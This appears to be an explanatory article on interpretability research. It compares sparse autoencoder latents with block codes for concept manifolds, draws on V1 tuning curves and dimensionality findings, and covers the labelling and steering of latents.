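All three codes reconstruct the circle exactly, with two active latents per edge. But the latents in the largest dictionary look far more selective, and a researcher who inspected them one at a time might count 36 concepts. An L1 penalty also favours the larger dictionaries because they need less total activity, although most of the reduction comes with the first 12 latents.

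This circle is a concept manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a property varies. Latents tile a manifold when together they cover it and each responds to a small region. Training objectives other than sparseness penalties can also produce tiling. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) derives the best code for a circle under one such objective and obtains overlapping local receptive fields.

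### Tuning curves in V1

Neurons in V1 also tile orientation, but their ranges overlap widely. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* reports that the orientation tuning curves of 408 macaque V1 neurons have a median width of 23 degrees, measured as a standard deviation. If the curve is bell-shaped, a neuron with this width responds above half its peak to about 54 of the 180 degrees of orientation, or 30 percent, and its lifetime S is 0.55. By the averaging rule, an edge on average drives 30 percent of such neurons above half their peak.

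Units in sparse coding models respond to narrower ranges of orientation than V1 neurons do. *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity* reports that the tuning bandwidths of a sparse coding model's units peaked at 8.5 degrees, compared with 19.1 degrees for 308 macaque neurons.

These broad curves are compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that V1 neurons exceeded half their peak for only about half a percent of natural images, because a V1 neuron's response can depend on position, stripe width, curvature and colour as well as orientation. If a neuron responds only when each of four unrelated properties falls within its preferred 30 percent of the range, it will respond to 0.8 percent of images. With five properties, the figure is 0.2 percent. Moderate preferences on several continuous scales can therefore give a neuron very high lifetime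 sparseness, even if it doesn't detect a distinct kind of thing.

A lifetime sparseness score cannot distinguish a neuron tuned to an edge's orientation from one that responds to a particular person. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the stimulus gradually. As an edge rotates, one orientation-tuned neuron's response fades while its neighbour's grows, and the order in which they respond reveals the underlying scale.

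The spacing along that scale can also change with experience. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* reports that when mice saw one orientation more often than others, their neurons responded to it less, but orientations near it became easier to tell apart.

### The dimensions of mouse V1

The number of dimensions a population's activity occupies depends on how finely its neurons tile a quantity, as well as on how many quantities there are. If neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves cover orientation evenly, and each curve has a standard deviation of 23 degrees, four principal components capture at least 95 percent of the variation in their responses. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, it takes 16, although there is still only one angle.

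In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues measured the dimensionality of activity in mouse V1. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once while mice viewed nearly 3,000 natural images, according to the Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019). The variance along the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n, a decline so slow that the first ten of 2,800 components would hold only 34 percent of the variance. The pattern also held for white-noise images, so it did not simply come from the statistics of natural scenes.

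Stringer and colleagues then proved a limit on how slowly the variance can fall. A smooth code is one in which a small change to the stimulus causes only a small change in the response. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) states the result for stimuli that vary along d dimensions. For the code to be continuous and differentiable, the variance of the nth component must fall faster than n^−α, where

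α = 1 + 2/d

A single loop, such as orientation, shows where the formula comes from. The population's response can be written as a sum of waves that each repeat a whole number of times around the loop, so the nth component has a frequency roughly proportional to n. Turning the edge slightly changes a high-frequency wave more than a low-frequency one, and the population's total sensitivity to a small turn is proportional to the sum of n² times the variance of component n. If the variance falls as n^−α, this sum is finite only when α is above 3, which is 1 + 2/d with d = 1. With more dimensions, many more waves share each frequency, so frequency grows only as n^(1/d) and the limit becomes 1 + 2/d.

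For natural images, d is very large, so the limit is close to 1, near the measured value. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) adds that a code can be continuous but not differentiable if its exponent is between 1 and the limit, and cannot be continuous if its exponent is below 1. The theory also predicts a steeper decline for simpler sets of stimuli, which the researchers' experiments confirmed.

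*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1 as well, though from only 166 neurons. In artificial networks trained to classify images, the exponents were well below 1. They were slightly higher in networks trained to resist small, misleading changes to an image, which fits the theory.

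*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the 1/n pattern. Using new statistical methods for noisy recordings, it finds that two exponents describe mouse V1 better than one. The variance of the later components declines faster than Stringer and colleagues reported, so the code has substantially fewer dimensions. This is still consistent with the smoothness limit, which a faster decline satisfies more easily.

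These two results matter here because they describe the population's activity as a smooth surface with many dimensions, and counting selective neurons reveals little about such a surface. They don't show how sparse the neurons' activity is, because rotating the axes of activity space would leave every principal component's variance unchanged but could turn a sparse code into a dense one.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

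Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose that interpretability tools should look for manifolds directly. They model an activation as

**x** = **m**₁ + **m**₂ + … + **m**ₛ

where each **m** is a point on a different concept manifold and s is much smaller than the number of manifolds available. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Otherwise, describing an activation means saying which concepts are present and where on its manifold each one lies. Only the first part has to be sparse.

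They assume that each manifold fits within a subspace of b dimensions. A block is a group of b dictionary vectors that span such a subspace, and the code holds b coordinates for each block. The block penalty counts active blocks instead of active latents:

½‖**x** − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of blocks that are not zero)

Fel and colleagues derive this penalty from a simple probability model. Each block is active with probability π, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the activation contains noise of variance σ². The most probable code then minimises the expression above, with λ = σ² log[V(1 − π)/π].

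Suppose π is 0.001 and the ball has radius 10. The penalty for activating a block is then 9.9σ² if it has one dimension and 15.2σ² if it has three. Activating three separate one-dimensional latents would give a total penalty of 29.7σ². The figures depend on the units of measurement, but the penalty always applies once when a concept is present, and the concept can then vary within its block without further penalty.

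The encoder uses a block's norm, the overall length of its coordinates, to determine whether the block is active. If three blocks have coordinates (3, 4), (1, 0) and (−2, 2), their norms are 5, 1 and about 2.8, so an encoder that keeps one block keeps the first. The encoder can't use individual coordinates for this because rotating a block's axes changes them without changing the point they describe. Coordinates can also be negative, since a manifold may surround the origin.

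Fel and colleagues built three versions. The "vanilla" version keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian version does the same but requires the vectors within a block to be at right angles to each other, and uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm. With a threshold of 1, it would shrink (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2), weakening the concept without changing its direction.

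### A test with known manifolds

The researchers tested the method on 128 artificial factors in 128 dimensions. Half were single directions, and the rest were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and disks. Each of the 300,000 training points was a noiseless sum of four randomly chosen factors. After training, the researchers matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the factor's variance that block reconstructed.

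The three block methods recovered 0.93 to 0.97 of the variance per factor. An oracle that was told which factors were active recovered 0.99, and a TopK SAE recovered 0.53. The SAE's score counts only its best-fitting latents, as many as the factor had dimensions. The low score therefore means that no small group of latents described the factor, though other latents may have held the rest of the information.

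Multidimensional units are not enough on their own. An earlier method called MFA also represents concepts as low-dimensional regions, but it assumes that each activation comes from only one region. Its recovery score was 0.38, lower than the SAE's, and rose to 0.88 when the researchers let its regions add together.

The test favoured block methods because the data followed exactly the model behind the penalty. It shows that blocks can recover sums of manifolds when the activations contain them, but it cannot show that a real network's activations do.

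### What a block code saves and what it costs

For real activations, with no true factors to compare against, Fel and colleagues asked which code gives the shortest description. They add up four costs, in bits:

description length = which blocks are active + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

The cost of saying which units are active is where blocks help most. Suppose eight three-dimensional concepts are present:

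- A block code has to choose 8 of 10,000 blocks, which takes log₂ C(10,000, 8) ≈ 91 bits.
- An SAE with the same 30,000 vectors has to choose 24 single latents, which takes log₂ C(30,000, 24) ≈ 278 bits.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Both codes use 24 numbers, but the block code needs 187 fewer bits because one label identifies three coordinates.

The saving disappears if the extra coordinates are not needed. Choosing 10 latents out of 30,000 takes 127 bits. At 3 bits per coordinate, an SAE that needs only 10 latents uses 157 bits in total, while the eight blocks use 163. A block code also reserves the same number of dimensions for every concept, so a concept that needs only one of a block's three dimensions leaves two spare, and training may fill them with something unrelated.

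The length of a description also depends on how accurate it has to be. To set a standard, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, more and more coarsely and tested whether simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) hardly fell until the activations retained only about 80 percent of their variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 percent of the variance to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. The fidelity at which to compare codes therefore depends on the task, even for one model.

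At the 80 percent level, the Grassmannian version described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions for every number of blocks and level of sparsity tested. Its best block size was two to four dimensions and fell slightly as the dictionary grew. For the vanilla version, the best size was one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. The differences between nearby sizes were small, and Fel and colleagues regard only the general direction of the result as reliable.

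Their comparison also used the same number of blocks at every block size, so a code with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many vectors as the single-direction code. The description length includes a penalty for the larger dictionary, but a comparison with the same total number of vectors, as in the worked example, would be a stricter test.

### Why "three dimensions" depends on the measure

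Fel and colleagues also measured how many of their dimensions the blocks use. They relied mainly on the stable rank, which is 1 if a block's activity lies along one direction and equals the block's number of dimensions if the activity varies equally in all of them. The average stable rank settled at about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions.

Another measure, the effective rank, is larger because it gives more weight to directions with little variance. It was about 10 out of 16 for two of the three versions. A typical 16-dimensional block therefore has a few strong directions and several weaker ones. The weaker ones could be part of the concept's geometry, or they could be unrelated activity that the block captured because it had spare dimensions.

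### Curves and lighting

The clearest example of tiling comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers found neurons in its early layers that detect curves at particular orientations, and an SAE later revealed more detectors for orientations in between. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian version of the SAE with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that was active for curves at every orientation from 0 to 360 degrees.

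As a synthetic curve turned through a full circle, the block's activity traced a closed loop. The researchers decomposed this loop into waves, as in the argument about mouse V1. The wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59 percent of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18 percent, and the one that repeats three times for 12 percent. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for curves 180 degrees apart, which may explain why some of the network's neurons respond to both.

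Any smooth loop can be written as a sum of waves, so the researchers checked whether noise could have produced the faster ones. They replaced everything except the first wave with random noise of the same strength. The second and third waves then held only 0.04 percent each, far below the measured values. The faster waves are therefore real, but they need not represent extra concepts, because any population with tuning curves narrower than a simple cosine will produce them.

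Fel and colleagues looked for blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above each one. One block's norm closely followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both blocks were active for all twelve models.

These blocks respond to a property of the scene rather than to one kind of object. But the amount of sunlight is a single number, so a single latent could in principle track it. The researchers expect an SAE to divide lighting among many latents, one for each region and intensity. The match between the block's norm and the amount of sunlight doesn't test that prediction.

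### What ordinary SAEs do with manifolds

If a tiled manifold can always absorb more latents, enlarging an SAE may reveal few new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works out when this would happen. Suppose the ith most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, extra latents mostly go to new features. If β is smaller, they accumulate on common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents.

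With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, so many latents were used to represent a single common manifold that an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When SAEs were trained on hollow spheres, on which every point has the same length, some spheres could take more than 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned a pair of opposite latents for each axis, as in the four-latent code for orientation.

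The difference may come from the fixed thresholds of the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders that the paper tested, a limitation Hindupur and colleagues describe. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.985 is active only within 10 degrees of its direction. On a circle of radius 2, the same latent is active within 60 degrees, and on a circle of radius 0.5 it is never active. A TopK encoder, which has no fixed threshold, could still tile the manifold.

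The evidence from real networks is mixed. If many latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, each latent's dictionary vector would be nearly identical to its neighbours'. The paper reports few such vectors in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and more in an SAE for InceptionV1, though some of those may be duplicates.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined known manifolds in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, including years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

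- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold and is active everywhere on it.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different regions, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Five SAE designs were trained with 64 to 256 active latents, and the analysis covered the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past its number of dimensions, so these SAEs were mostly in the dilution regime.

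The tuning curves for years show that most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. An SAE can therefore use both periodic and local latents for what people would regard as a single scale.

Latents that represent the same manifold can be grouped after training, but similar directions are a poor guide. In the 36-latent code for orientation, the vectors for horizontal and vertical edges point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted the model

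P(**s**) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they are rarely active together. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two latents belong to the same manifold.

This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as a workaround. Latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings. The comparison with other grouping methods used only three manifolds with three latents each.

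### The case for keeping single directions

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads that geometry over many latents. So researchers can train an ordinary SAE and look for groups of latents afterwards. These groups can have as many dimensions as the concept requires, whereas the block methods that Fel and colleagues tested use one block size for the whole dictionary.

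Blocks also make it harder to tell one concept from two. If two properties often occur together, a block could hold both and be active when either is present. If each property has its own latent, a researcher can see when one is active without the other. Fel and colleagues report that the best single block detected ImageNet categories better than the best single SAE latent. But they trained a classifier to choose the most useful direction within each block, which can't be done with a single latent, so part of the advantage may come from the extra fitting.

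If activations vary in strength and the SAE uses fixed thresholds, tiling may stop after a few latents per manifold. In a large dictionary, several single latents can describe what a block describes, and Fel and colleagues found that the advantage of blocks in reconstruction shrank as dictionaries grew. They also suspect that their blocks would suit language and video poorly, because neither the sparseness penalty nor the encoder accounts for order in time.

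The evidence for blocks is strongest where researchers have independent reasons to expect a continuous quantity, as with curve orientation. For features that are either present or absent, a block's extra coordinates would add no information.

### Reading heatmaps, labelling latents and steering

A heatmap shows where in an image a latent is active. If the latent covers only one tile of a manifold, a blank patch may contain the same concept at a different value. The heatmap of a latent for curves at 40 degrees would be blank over most of a circle's outline, even though the whole outline is curved. A block's norm shows where the concept is present, and the block's coordinates show its value there.

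Fel and colleagues display the coordinates as colours. They find the three directions in which a block's activity varies most and assign these to red, green and blue. Two patches with similar colours therefore have similar values of the same concept. Colours can't be compared across blocks, because each block has its own axes. Maps from blocks were also smoother than maps for single directions, by a factor of about five for four-dimensional blocks with 64 blocks active.

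People usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For a tile, this gives a label such as "curve at 40 degrees", which is accurate but omits the scale the latent belongs to. A better method is to vary the suspected property step by step and plot the responses of several latents together. If their tuning curves overlap in order, the latents should share one label and not be counted as separate concepts.

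Steering means changing a network's activations to change its output. The circle of edge orientations shows why steering with one latent can fail. A horizontal edge is at (1, 0) and an edge at 45 degrees is at (0, 1). Adding the vector for 45 degrees to the horizontal edge gives (1, 1), which is too long and corresponds to 22.5 degrees. Adding three times that vector instead gives (1, 3), which corresponds to about 36 degrees and is more than three times too long. No multiple of the vector will reach 45 degrees, because the first coordinate stays at 1. The researcher has to replace the old coordinates with (0, 1).

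Halfway along a straight line from the activation for a horizontal edge to the one for a vertical edge is (0, 0), which has no orientation. The activation has to follow the circle to turn the edge smoothly.

Fel and colleagues tried this kind of steering on SDXL, which generates images from text. They found blocks for concepts such as pretzels, hats and coffee, and fitted a flexible grid to the activations that each block normally produces. They then generated images with the block set to one grid point at a time. Neighbouring points gave similar pictures of the same thing, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. These results are examples chosen for display. A stronger test would measure, over many prompts, how often the intended property changes and how often something else changes with it.
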